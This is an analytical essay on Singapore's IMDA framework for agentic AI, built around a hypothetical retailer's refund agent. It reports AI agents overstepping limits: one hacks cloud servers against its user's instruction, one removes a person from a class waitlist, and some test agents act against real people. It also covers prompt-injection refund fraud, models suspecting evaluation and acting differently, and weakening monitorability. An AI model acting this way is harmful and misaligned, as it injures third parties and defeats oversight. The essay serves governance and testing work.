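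A small retailer is unlikely to get a large technology company to change its standard terms. IMDA's working group acknowledged that parties with more bargaining power can disclaim liability for many incidents by stating that agents may behave unexpectedly and leaving everyone else to accept the risk. Narrowing the use case is therefore the most dependable of these measures, because it needs nobody's consent. If the platform does not log tool calls, the retailer can remove the payment tool and have employees issue the refunds. The retailer would then give up much of the benefit of having an agent, with very little loss to the supplier.

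### What users are told, and what they are asked to do

The fourth dimension of the agentic framework, end-user responsibility, distinguishes people who interact with an agent, such as the retailer's customers, from people who use one in their work. IMDA recommends transparency for both groups and training for the second.

The closest material from 2020 is the section on communicating with stakeholders. The table compares what each text recommends for a customer.

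| What the customer gets | 2020 framework | Agentic framework |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that she is dealing with AI | Yes, for instance in a product description | Yes, in the interface at the point of interaction |
| What the system can do | Expected behaviour in normal use | The actions and decisions it is authorised to take |
| Reasons for a decision | Encouraged, to the same standard as for human decisions | Not on the list |
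| A way to opt out | To be considered, given the risk and the alternatives | Not on the list |
| A way to challenge a decision | Human review where a fully automated decision has a material effect | A human contact for malfunctions and complaints |
| Her own responsibilities | Not to manipulate or disrupt the system | Such as double-checking the agent's information; she may also set her own approval limits |

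The newer advice is better on what an agent may do and where to state this, but weaker on what happens after a decision goes against a customer. A human contact could listen to the customer's complaint without having the power to reverse the decision. The older recommendations presumably still apply, since the agentic framework builds on them, but a retailer that read only the newer text would not find them.

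Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, provides this kind of transparency for its human resources agents. It tells users that they are dealing with AI whenever they interact with an agent. Factsheets list what each agent can do, such as comparing candidates with a job's requirements, and what it cannot do, such as making hiring decisions or starting changes to workers' records. When the Recruiter Agent helps screen candidates, it shows the data it considered, the main factors and any uncertainties.

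Listing what an agent cannot do is a good practice that other deployers could easily copy. The explanations have two limits. IMDA warns in its advice on oversight that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The explanations also go to the recruiter, who is the user, and the case study mentions none for a rejected candidate, although the candidate was the person the organisation owed an explanation under the 2020 framework.

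### Training, and the skills that training protects

IMDA recommends that people who work with agents learn when to use them, how to instruct them, and how they commonly fail, for instance by getting stuck in a loop after an error. It also recommends refresher training and an easy way to report wrong actions, so that the organisation can fix the process.

Ant International, a payments company, gives its employees more direct control. It is trialling a system in which an employee describes a goal in ordinary language and an "agent builder" turns it into a written procedure. The employee can edit the procedure, and the builder converts it into code only after she confirms it. Compliance officers and other specialists can read the same document. The finished workflow includes checks, such as having other language models verify an answer, and it stops after a set number of failed attempts.

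In Ant's example, an employee wants to detect reverse shell attacks, in which malicious code on a company computer connects outwards to the attacker and so avoids defences against incoming connections. She has no established procedure, so the builder proposes one that examines file names, file locations and destination addresses. This gives her far more control than a warning notice would. But she may be relying on the builder for the expertise she needs to judge its proposal, and Ant does not report how often the resulting workflows miss an attack.

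Training cannot fully replace the experience of doing the job, which is why IMDA is concerned about agents taking over entry-level tasks. The 2020 framework called for staff to be trained to interpret AI output and notice its limits, but did not address the risk that they might forget how to work without AI. Skill loss also weakens the human oversight that the rest of the 2026 framework relies on. For example, an employee who has never handled ordinary refund claims will find it harder to recognise an unusual one.

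To preserve core skills, IMDA recommends "work exposure" as well as training. The retailer could provide it by having employees handle a random 5% (100) of its 2,000 daily claims without the agent. That would maintain their skills but would not prepare the retailer for an outage. If each claim takes five minutes by hand, 2,000 claims take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. A retailer that had cut its team to five could not keep up, however well trained they were. The framework's approach to continuity focuses mainly on what staff know, but continuity also depends on how many staff remain.

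### Responsibility without control

One objection to end-user responsibility is that it burdens the people with the least control. The customer did not choose the model and cannot see the agent's instructions or logs. If she has to double-check everything the agent tells her, using it saves her little effort compared with reading the returns policy herself. IMDA's working group similarly worried that every company in the chain could rely on disclaimers, leaving the burden on end users.

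The group's hypothetical case illustrates the problem. Alice uses a personal assistant agent whose terms make her responsible for whatever it does. As the agentic framework asks of users, she tells it to get her permission before any sensitive task. It has to book her a place in a popular class at midnight, but the document holding her details is offline while the cloud company that stores it does maintenance. Despite her instruction, the agent hacks into the company's servers, causing further disruption and exposing other people's files. According to its recorded reasoning, it would normally have consulted her, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

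Under the framework, users' responsibilities add to the deployer's and do not replace them. IMDA states that organisations are responsible for enabling users to act responsibly, and that users should get enough information to hold the organisation accountable. This is fair for tasks and accounts. For example, a retailer that asks a customer to check a delivery date must still test its agent.

It is less convincing for liability. A deployer can show users a sentence such as "please double-check all information" as helpful advice and later use it as a defence in court. The framework does not advise against this. The working group said in the discussion paper that developers should not overstate an agent's reliability and then use sweeping disclaimers to avoid responsibility. IMDA could add that statement to the framework, where more deployers would read it.

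### A malicious message and a wrong refund

Suppose a man has obtained the order number for another customer's S$900 refrigerator. He writes to the retailer and hides instructions in his message that make its agent skip the approval step and send the money to his card. The confirmation email gives him the customer's name and address. The retailer had set its S$100 limit only in the agent's instructions, so the payment software accepted the larger amount.

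The framework settles most questions about who should have done what. The retailer should have enforced the limit in the payment software, tested the agent with hostile messages, and known from its contracts what the model and platform companies had promised. Under the framework, the retailer also has to explain the incident to the customer and cannot simply blame the software or a supplier. Its logs and the agent's identity record should show what happened.

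Existing law determines who pays when AI causes harm. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that principles such as tort liability apply in these cases, and that Singapore's laws on matters such as safety and personal data apply to organisations that deploy AI.

Contract law governs the retailer's claims against its suppliers. If the platform company promised to block payments above a set limit and failed to, the retailer could sue for breach. If the company promised only to provide software that "may behave unexpectedly", the retailer probably has no claim, although two Singapore statutes restrict disclaimers in some circumstances. The woman whose order it was can rely on her own contract with the retailer, but she generally cannot enforce the retailer's contract with the platform company, because under the doctrine of privity only the parties to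 a contract can enforce it.

A person can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and caused a loss that was not too remote. The woman's claim against the retailer looks much easier to prove than one against the model developer, whose relationship with her is distant. IMDA's group doubted that even the provider of Alice's agent was close enough to the victims to owe them a duty, since such a duty might be owed to the whole world.

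Foreseeability should cause fewer problems here than in Alice's case. The law generally requires only that the type of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Losing money to a prompt injection attack is a well-known risk, so the retailer need not have foreseen the man's exact wording. Proof is also simpler than usual because anyone can check whether the payment software had a limit, whereas some members of the group thought it might be impossible to establish what went wrong inside a model.

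The standard of care that deployers must meet is harder to determine. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Jeyaretnam, president of the Singapore International Commercial Court, pointed out in the speech *Adapting Commercial Law for the Advent of AI* (2026) that the decision left open what a deployer must do to discharge its duty. It is unclear whether the airline could have defended itself by proving that its training, testing and monitoring were adequate, even though the answer was wrong.

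If adequate precautions are a defence, a retailer that followed the agentic framework could save money in court by producing its records of testing and oversight. If they are not, it pays for the agent's mistakes however careful it was. The framework might also be used against the retailer. A court does not have to follow voluntary guidance, but a retailer that relied on a prompt after IMDA had publicly advised hard limits would struggle to argue that its choice was reasonable.

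The leaked address falls under the Personal Data Protection Act 2012, which IMDA's paper leaves aside. The Act requires organisations to make reasonable security arrangements for personal data, and a retailer remains responsible for data that a supplier processes on its behalf. The regulator, the PDPC, can therefore act even if the woman has lost no money. In law the PDPC is IMDA, so the agency that advises the retailer on agents could also penalise it for the leak.

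### What *Quoine v B2C2* decided

Singapore's leading case on automated contracts predates agents built on language models. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded through its own software. After Quoine failed to update some of its systems, the exchange lost access to outside prices and automatically placed orders on behalf of some customers. B2C2's program was set to offer ether at 10 bitcoin per unit when the market was almost empty. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

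The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) ruled for B2C2 by a majority. It held that two programs can form a binding contract even if neither owner knows about it or its terms beforehand. Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, which at common law requires one side to be mistaken about a term of the contract and the other side to know of the mistake. The majority found no such mistake. The programs had worked exactly as designed, and the customers' mistake was to assume the exchange would not break down.

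The majority also held that when software makes the contract, it is the programmer's knowledge that counts, because a court can trace a deterministic program's output back to what the programmer intended. IMDA and Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* both summarise this as the programmer's state of mind when the program was written, but the majority also counted knowledge gained at any time until the contract was formed. Otherwise someone could discover that a program was profiting from other people's mistakes, leave it running and claim to have known nothing when it was written.

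One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." In his view, a court could undo the trade if any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, provided that undoing it did not harm third parties.

### How far the case reaches agents

The first part of the ruling probably extends to agents. The majority stressed that the parties had chosen to trade through software and were content with what it did, at least within its programmed parameters. A retailer that lets an agent make offers has made a similar choice. But an agent that bargains in ordinary language may have no clear parameters, which is another reason to set hard limits on what it can offer as well as what it can pay.

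The reasoning about knowledge is much harder to extend to a language model, which can respond differently to the same message without anyone having programmed the particular response. The developer trained the model and the retailer wrote its instructions, but neither may have contemplated what it did. Jeyaretnam thought it "just a matter of time" before a similar dispute arose over an agent. He said Mance's test might suit autonomous systems better, but stressed that his remarks on such systems were only one judge's views and did not bind later courts.

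The case has little bearing on the man with the malicious message, because he knew the refund was wrong and no court would need to look for knowledge inside a machine. It matters more for an honest error between two agents. Suppose the retailer's agent means to offer S$60 for a cracked kettle but offers S$6,000, and the customer's shopping agent accepts. On the majority's approach, a court might have to ask what the shopping agent's developer knew, even though the developer knew nothing about the kettle. On Mance's approach, the retailer could probably undo the deal, because anyone could see that the offer was a mistake.

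Mance's approach gives the more sensible result here, but it would be less predictable in closer cases, such as an offer of S$90 for a S$60 kettle, which might be an error or a gesture of goodwill. IMDA's paper raises the same concern about commercial certainty. It also warns that, under the majority's approach, companies might avoid liability by arguing that their agents had behaved unexpectedly.

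Businesses can deal with some of this by contract. The majority observed that the traders in *Quoine* had not bargained for a right to review their trades. IMDA's paper gives the example of a company that checks its agent's purchases once a week and secures a right to reverse them within that time. This seems fair between two companies. But if the retailer reserved the right to cancel anything its agent promised, its customers could never rely on what the agent told them.

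### When everyone was careful

Losses are hardest to allocate when they occur even though everyone took reasonable care, as may have happened in Alice's case. Some members of IMDA's group argued that agents are known to be unpredictable, so anyone who develops, deploys or uses one has accepted the risk. On that view, almost any loss would be foreseeable, and Alice would have accepted the risk as much as the company that sold her the agent.

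The group also considered strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove fault. One company, perhaps chosen for its finances or its closeness to the harm, could pay the victim first and then recover shares from the others. Victims would no longer have to investigate a chain of six actors. But companies might face unlimited claims and stay out of the market, and careful developers would be treated like careless ones. Singapore's existing product liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI, whereas the European Union's revised rules will cover defective AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

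Most of the group thought the common law could handle many cases with some adaptation, and the paper recommends no particular reform. It suggests compromises, such as limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or capping the amount of damages. The AI Verify Foundation proposed no-fault insurance in 2024 to cover such losses when they would otherwise go uncompensated, but insurance is outside the paper's scope.

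## Technical controls and testing

A deployer's safeguards and tests help determine whether it took reasonable care. The third dimension of the agentic framework covers both, along with how to introduce an agent gradually and monitor it afterwards. The closest material in the 2020 framework is the part on operations management.

### From a model to an agent

PDPC asked organisations to know where their data came from, to check that it was accurate, complete and recent, and to train and test a model on separate datasets. It also listed properties that make a model easier to trust. The table compares the main items with their closest equivalents for agents.

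| Item in 2020 | For a credit-scoring model | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | The training data is accurate and recent | The policies and records it looks up are current |
| Explainability | The retailer can say why a customer scored badly | A log shows the agent's plan and stated reasoning |
| Robustness | The model copes with errors and invalid input | The agent copes when a tool fails or a message is hostile |
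| Reproducibility | An independent team can get the same results from the documentation | Results stay consistent over repeated runs |
| Auditability | Someone can assess the algorithm, data and design | A complete record of the agent's steps survives |

Reproducibility changes the most. A credit model normally gives the same application the same score each time, but an agent may handle the same message differently. IMDA therefore recommends running each test several times, sometimes with small changes to the input.

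Auditability has become more important. PDPC considered it one of the more resource-intensive measures and said it might suit only certain features or situations, whereas IMDA recommends logging for agents in general. The retailer can rerun a credit model to find out why it refused someone, but the agent may never take the same path through a case again, so the log may be the only evidence of what happened.

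### AI Verify and the first starter kit

AI Verify, a 2022 toolkit, gave companies a way to check principles like these. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes the AI Verify testing framework as a process checklist based on 11 governance principles. One item recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms. A company can use such a checklist to confirm that it tests its chatbot, but it also needs to know what makes a test good.

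IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation looked for answers by having companies test real products. Their Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that used generative AI, according to an announcement on PR Newswire. The pilot's main report, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), lists what participants asked for, including shared practices, standards on what to test and how, more automation, and accreditation for testing. The work continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* dates to February 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

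The starter kit came out of the pilot. IMDA took comments on a draft until 25 June 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, and published version 1.0 in January 2026. An earlier version covered the risks of hallucination, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts, and version 1.0 added bias in decision making.

Under the kit, a company first identifies the relevant risks and sets a passing mark for each, then runs the tests, and finally decides whether the application is good enough to release. The company tests the output of the whole application first, then tests components to find the cause of a failure. To test the output of its ordinary chatbot, the retailer might ask it 500 questions about the returns policy and count the wrong answers. If the chatbot often said 60 days instead of 30, a component test could show whether it had retrieved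 the wrong document or misread the right one.

IMDA does not set a universal passing mark, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a shop's chatbot. It recommends some public benchmarks, but in January 2026 it was still developing the ones on Singapore's law and general facts. It recommends none for bias and data leakage, because those tests depend too much on what the application does and what data it holds. A small retailer would have to write these tests itself or pay someone to do it.

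The kit also connects the agentic framework to the 2024 generative AI framework, a link missing from the agentic framework itself. The agentic framework refers readers to the kit, which IMDA describes as an expansion of the 2024 framework's "testing and assurance" dimension. The kit may also have influence abroad. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* reports that Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on AI Verify and the kit.

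### Controls for each part of an agent

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can misuse tools and mislead other agents, so IMDA gives sample controls for the components that chatbots lack. The table applies these controls to the refund agent.

| Component | Sample controls | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Have the agent check its plan against the user's instructions, and ask if anything is unclear | It asks whether the customer wants a refund or a new kettle |
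| Tools | Strict input formats; no permission to change sensitive data unless the task requires it | The payment tool accepts only an order number and an amount |
| Protocols | A list of trusted servers; a sandbox for running code | It connects only to the order system and the payment company |
| Interaction between agents | Structured messages in place of free text; limits on shared memory | An agent that examines photographs returns "damaged" or "not damaged" |

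The planning controls are the weakest because they mostly depend on the model's own judgement. A model that has misread a request may misread it again when it checks its plan. Ordinary software can enforce the controls on tools and protocols as hard limits, which IMDA generally prefers. The structured message is useful because a single word cannot carry hostile instructions, though the agent that reads the photographs could still be fooled into choosing the wrong word.

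IMDA also recommends runtime controls, which operate while the agent is working. For example, a rate limit caps how often the agent can use a tool. This cap would limit the loss if a customer claimed 200 refunds overnight.

A company can apply some controls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard connection between agents and tools. Since requests pass through it, the company can filter out sensitive data, log every call and block unknown servers in one place. These controls don't cover actions taken outside the protocol, such as an agent clicking through the staff website in a browser.

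Three of IMDA's case studies show how much these controls vary in strength. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. The hardware blocks any action outside the credential. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected area of the hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes. This is a strong defence against data leaks because the agent never receives the bank details. It is weaker against mistakes within the credential's limits. If the payroll were S$500,000 and the director allowed a 5% margin, the agent could still pay up to S$25,000 in wrong expense claims.

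Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires for a financial institution in Hong Kong. A second language model and a set of numerical scores assess each draft, and the system stops if the draft fails three times. The company says the system cut a job of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but does not say how many answers were wrong. Its fix for expired documents, which the agent had been relying on, is probably more instructive. The team labelled every document with its version and expiry date, and software now selects only current ones. This applies PDPC's earlier advice on the quality of training data to the documents an agent reads.

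Stability Solutions gives its internal agents wide access to company information but restricts Howard, its first agent for outsiders, to its own limited dataset. Employees also read each outside message before Howard receives it, though the company expects to stop this review as Howard improves. Such a review would hardly be practical for a retailer with 2,000 claims a day.

### What agent tests add

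Version 1.0 of the agentic framework already named IMDA's main new subjects for testing: whether the agent completes its task, follows policy and uses its tools properly. Version 1.5 also lists robustness. For the refund agent, these tests would cover different failures:

- **Task execution:** the customer with the cracked kettle should receive S$60.
- **Policy compliance:** the agent should ask for approval before it refunds more than S$100.
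- **Tool use:** it should look up the order before it pays, with the right order number.
- **Robustness:** if the payment service is slow to reply, it should not pay twice.

Testing only the result would not show whether an agent followed the right steps. An agent that paid a customer S$60 without looking at the order would pass if the customer happened to be honest. IMDA therefore recommends testing the whole workflow, including the reasoning and each tool call. It also recommends testing agents both alone and together, partly to see how the others are affected when an attacker compromises one.

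Marking these tests takes more work than marking a chatbot's answers. Ordinary software can check whether the agent called the right tool with the right amount, but it cannot easily judge a page of reasoning, so IMDA suggests using people or another language model for that. Someone also has to review the whole run, because every step can be acceptable while the sequence is not, as when the refund agent makes two valid tool calls to split a S$180 claim into two payments of S$90.

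### How much a clean test proves

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and nothing corrects its errors, it completes the whole task about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20, if the errors are independent). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.95% of steps right, or one mistake in 2,000 steps. If checks along the way caught and repaired half of the mistakes, the success rate would rise from 82% to about 90%.

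A single test run is not enough. Based on the same figures, this agent would probably succeed in one run, but it would succeed in all five of five runs only about 37% of the time.

Rare failures are harder to rule out. Suppose the retailer runs 300 independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of clean runs. With 2,000 claims a day, a 1% failure rate would still mean 20 mishandled claims daily. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

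This calculation assumes the test cases resemble the real ones. Running ten cases 30 times each would also produce 300 clean runs, but it would mostly show that the agent handles those ten cases well.

It also assumes that failures occur at random, which is wrong for fraud. A dishonest customer can keep rewording his message until something works. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, he would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The retailer therefore needs testers who search for weaknesses as a fraudster would, and a refund cap to limit losses from the weaknesses they miss.

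### Testing agents that use a computer

Google and three government agencies tested computer-use agents for about four months from August 2025. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) and IMDA's case study describe three uses.

| Use | Successes | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Checking government websites | Found planted faults, including inactive pages and filler text | None described |
| Safety-testing chatbots | Handled prompts in varied languages and formats | Had difficulty reproducing long responses; sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to |
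| Applying for social assistance | Guided users through complex applications | Often included personal details the application did not need |

Planting faults was a good choice because the testers already knew the right answers. The other two uses show the value of realistic conditions and detailed logs. Real chatbots loaded slowly and limited the number of messages, so the testers could see whether the agent could recover. The logs showed why the agent had overshared, so the developers could write more specific instructions.

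CSA concluded that agents can "reliably" test chatbots at scale, though it acknowledged some errors. "Reliably" seems generous, because an agent that copies long text badly may miss a dangerous sentence near the end of a chatbot's long answer. Neither account includes an error rate, so a deployer cannot tell how much of the work a person would need to repeat.

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, wanted its internal agent to answer employees' questions about the business using only information they had the right to see. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested this with seven user accounts and four areas of data. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered conversations towards forbidden subjects, such as a hotel's revenue. They also gave the agent partly correct information about its own setup to see whether it would fill in the rest.

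The testers then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They needed this comparison because an agent can invent a revenue figure, and only the authorised answer shows whether it leaked the real one. IMDA describes the method in the framework and reports the results in a separate case study. The retailer could use the same design by posing as one customer and asking its agent about another customer's order.

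### Gradual rollout

Tests cannot cover everything an agent will encounter, so IMDA recommends releasing it in stages. A deployer can at first limit who uses the agent, which tools it has, or which systems it can reach.

GovTech used all three limits when it introduced coding assistants. It gave its own developers Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. During this phase, the assistants had no access to MCP servers and worked only on less sensitive systems. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and a list of approved servers, and had testers attack the new safeguards.

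The second phase extends access to developers in other agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. GovTech's own staff will get the approved servers first, starting with the one for Figma, a design tool. This order is sensible because the people with the most experience of the assistants will be the first to find problems with the new connections.

GovTech used some of what it learned to make the safeguards easier to work with. Developers can now choose a sandbox in which an assistant runs some commands without asking for approval. GovTech also replaced a complicated setup on each developer's computer with a managed gateway. These changes may well improve safety, because people tend to work around controls that slow them down. But in its account, GovTech gives no count of errors or blocked attacks and does not say what result would have delayed the second phase. A retailer that copied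 the plan should decide in advance what result would delay its own next phase. It might start with refunds under S$20 for a month, and raise the limit only if a recheck of 300 cases found no more than one mistake.

### Monitoring and change management

Once the agent is in use, IMDA recommends logging its behaviour, with priority for risky actions such as payments. The volume of logs makes this difficult, since the retailer's agent, at four steps a claim, would produce 8,000 entries a day. IMDA suggests three ways to find the important entries: fixed thresholds, such as a limit on calls to the same tool; statistical methods that pick out unusual behaviour; and other agents that monitor the first. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should halt the agent until a person has reviewed them.

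Even a good alert produces many false alarms when problems are rare. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 daily claims go wrong, and the alert catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the rest. An employee would receive about 49 alerts a day, about 40 of them false. The employee could review that many in a morning, but weeks of mostly false alarms could cause alert fatigue.

Version 1.5 adds change management, because a small modification can have large effects in a complex system. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events should trigger a review, including a new model or tool, a change in the business, a drop in performance and new legal requirements. The depth of the review depends on the risk. Minor changes, such as "prompt refinements", get a light review. Model updates and changes to autonomy may need a full review, and critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may call for a new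 risk assessment.

This is a valuable addition because test results describe the system as it was when tested. If the supplier updates the model, the 300 clean runs are much weaker evidence about the new one. But treating prompt refinements as minor is questionable, because under IMDA's own definition an agent's instructions help determine its autonomy. If a manager adds "be generous with regular customers" to the refund agent's prompt, she changes who gets money without changing the tools or the model. The retailer would do better to classify changes by what they could affect, and to rerun its refund tests after any change to the refund instructions.

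### The measures of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced three measures. The first was the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design the tests.
3. Analyse the test results and logs.
4. Keep monitoring and retesting.

The January kit mainly covered testing before release and put monitoring at the end of its last step. The new kit makes monitoring a separate step, which suits systems that can behave differently in use than in testing. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit helps firms examine which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made and whether it kept to its permissions. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon,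 Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave recent examples of failures the kit should help find. In one, an agent booking a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place could have passed that agent. In another, an agent gave a buyer a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

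The second measure was the first round of results from the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the minister, Josephine Teo, had announced in May. The AI Verify Foundation accredited five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation evaluates firms' technical skill, operations and finances. Each accreditation lasts one year and covers particular kinds of testing.

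Participants in the pilot had asked for such a scheme 17 months earlier. It should help a retailer that cannot judge a tester's competence. It gives less assurance about the agent, because a competent firm can still run a narrow test if that is all the client pays for. A customer who hears that an accredited firm tested the refund agent would need to know what the firm tested and which version of the agent it used.

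The third measure, the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, deals with attackers who use AI. Its more than 20 experts will work to strengthen the telecommunications and media sector's defences and share information about new attack methods. Its report, due in the first half of 2027, will probably matter more to a network operator than to a shop.

### When an agent suspects a test

All these tests rely on an agent behaving in use much as it did in the test. Findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, give reason to doubt this. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on the findings, says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation.

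A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In its own audits, Anthropic looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped the model's choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company published little on how the model's behaviour changed or by how much. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take risks because it believes nothing is at stake.

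This could greatly weaken the retailer's evidence. Suppose its agent suspected a test in 96% of the 300 clean runs and behaved more carefully in those. Only the other 12 runs would show how it acts when it does not suspect a test, and 12 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%. This is close to a worst case. An ordinary message about a cracked kettle probably looks less like a test than the institute's scenarios did, and many models may behave the same whether or not they suspect one. But the retailer cannot tell from the number of clean runs whether its agent suspected a test or behaved differently as a result.

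More realistic tests would give an agent fewer clues that it is being tested, but they can be dangerous. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. IMDA likewise advises deployers to weigh realism against the danger of giving an untested agent real tools. A retailer has an easier task because it can use copies of old claims and a dummy payment tool that gives the usual replies but moves no money.

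Monitoring after release avoids part of the problem, because the retailer sees what the agent does with actual customers and no longer has to imitate real work. But monitoring often relies on one AI system reading another's actions and written reasoning, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this method depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

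IMDA recommends monitoring several layers, including the model's reasoning, the tools it calls and its exchanges with users. The institute's findings suggest that deployers should rely least on the reasoning. The retailer's best evidence comes from records that the agent does not write. Every night, ordinary software could compare the payment company's list of refunds with the orders and approvals, and it would find a double payment or a missing approval regardless of what the agent logged. This check would run after the money had gone, so it would limit how long a fault lasts, but the refund cap would still be needed to limit each loss.

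Payment records would not reveal an agent that closes difficult complaints without resolving them, because no money moves. The retailer could detect this only by contacting a random sample of customers and asking whether anyone had dealt with their problem.

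## How the guidance is revised

Deployers also have to keep up with changes in the guidance. PDPC and IMDA both call their frameworks "living", meaning they intend to revise them after feedback. They have sometimes replaced a framework with a new edition, as PDPC did in 2020 and IMDA did in May 2026. At other times, Singapore has published a separate framework for a new technology and left the old one in force, unchanged.

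### Replacing a text or adding another

In 2019 PDPC offered the first edition of the Model AI Governance Framework "for consultation". A year later it dropped that phrase, called the second edition "living and voluntary", and said it aimed to update the text periodically to keep it relevant. No third edition followed, and IMDA was still citing the second in June 2026. The 2024 and 2026 frameworks dealt with newer technology instead.

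Because the old text is unchanged, a bank that built its credit-scoring controls on the 2020 framework did not have to redo them when AI agents came into use. But passages that no longer fit also stay in force. The 2020 framework still excludes companies that merely update off-the-shelf software. The agentic framework covers a retailer that gets an agent through such an update, but refers it to the 2020 text for the underlying practices. IMDA has not said that the retailer should ignore the exclusion, though common sense suggests it should.

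The arrangement also confuses outside readers. Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* calls the generative AI framework the "2024 edition" of the 2020 one, as if the newer framework had replaced the older. Stephenson Harwood lists the 2020 text as the framework "for Traditional AI", which is not in its title. PDPC wrote it for AI in general, but readers now see its scope as narrower, although the text has not changed.

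### From early text to fuller text

Singapore's agencies have developed all three frameworks in a similar way, by publishing early, inviting comments, and then issuing a fuller text, usually with examples from companies. The 2019 edition had one case study, from UCARE.AI, which predicts hospital bills, and acknowledged feedback from 19 organisations. The 2020 edition had examples in every section and acknowledged feedback from 38. For generative AI, IMDA began with a discussion paper in June 2023 and issued the final framework about a year later, after a public draft.

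| Subject | Early text | Fuller text | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 2019 edition, 23 January 2019 | 2020 framework, 21 January 2020 | 363 |
| Generative AI | Draft, 16 January 2024 | Final text, 30 May 2024 | 135 |
| Agents | Version 1.0, 22 January 2026 | Version 1.5, 20 May 2026 | 118 |

IMDA revised the agentic framework in about a third of the time PDPC took for the 2020 revision. However, about as much time passed between the draft and final versions of the generative AI framework. Version 1.0 seems to have served as a consultation draft, even though a minister launched it at Davos as guidance ready for use.

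Few companies would reorganise their controls around a draft, but a retailer that adopted the published version 1.0 in February had to check its work again in May. It did, however, have guidance to follow during the four months it would otherwise have spent waiting. Early publication is probably the better choice for agents, because companies were already deploying them, as long as readers understand that the first version is provisional. MDDI called it a living document in the launch statement.

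### Versions 1.0 and 1.5 compared

Version 1.5 is almost twice as long as version 1.0. Case studies fill roughly 17 pages, about two-thirds of the added length. To separate changes in the guidance from added examples, the table shows what the retailer with the refund agent would now have to do differently if it had fully followed version 1.0.

| Change in version 1.5 | New work for the retailer |
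|---|---|
| Preference for limits in software over limits in prompts | Move the S$100 refund limit from the agent's instructions to the payment software |
| More checks on human approval | Measure override rates and response times; make the agent wait if no approver is available |
| Change management | Decide which changes trigger a review, and how thorough each review should be |
| Central tracking of agent identities; permissions that expire | Little for one agent, a lot for fifty |
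| More attention to agents from outside providers | None for an agent built in-house; questions for the supplier of a bought one |
| Risks between agents | None for one agent; structured messages and limits on shared memory for several |
| Platform providers separated from system providers | None, though it may help in drafting contracts |
| Controls and logging listed as parts of an agent | None |
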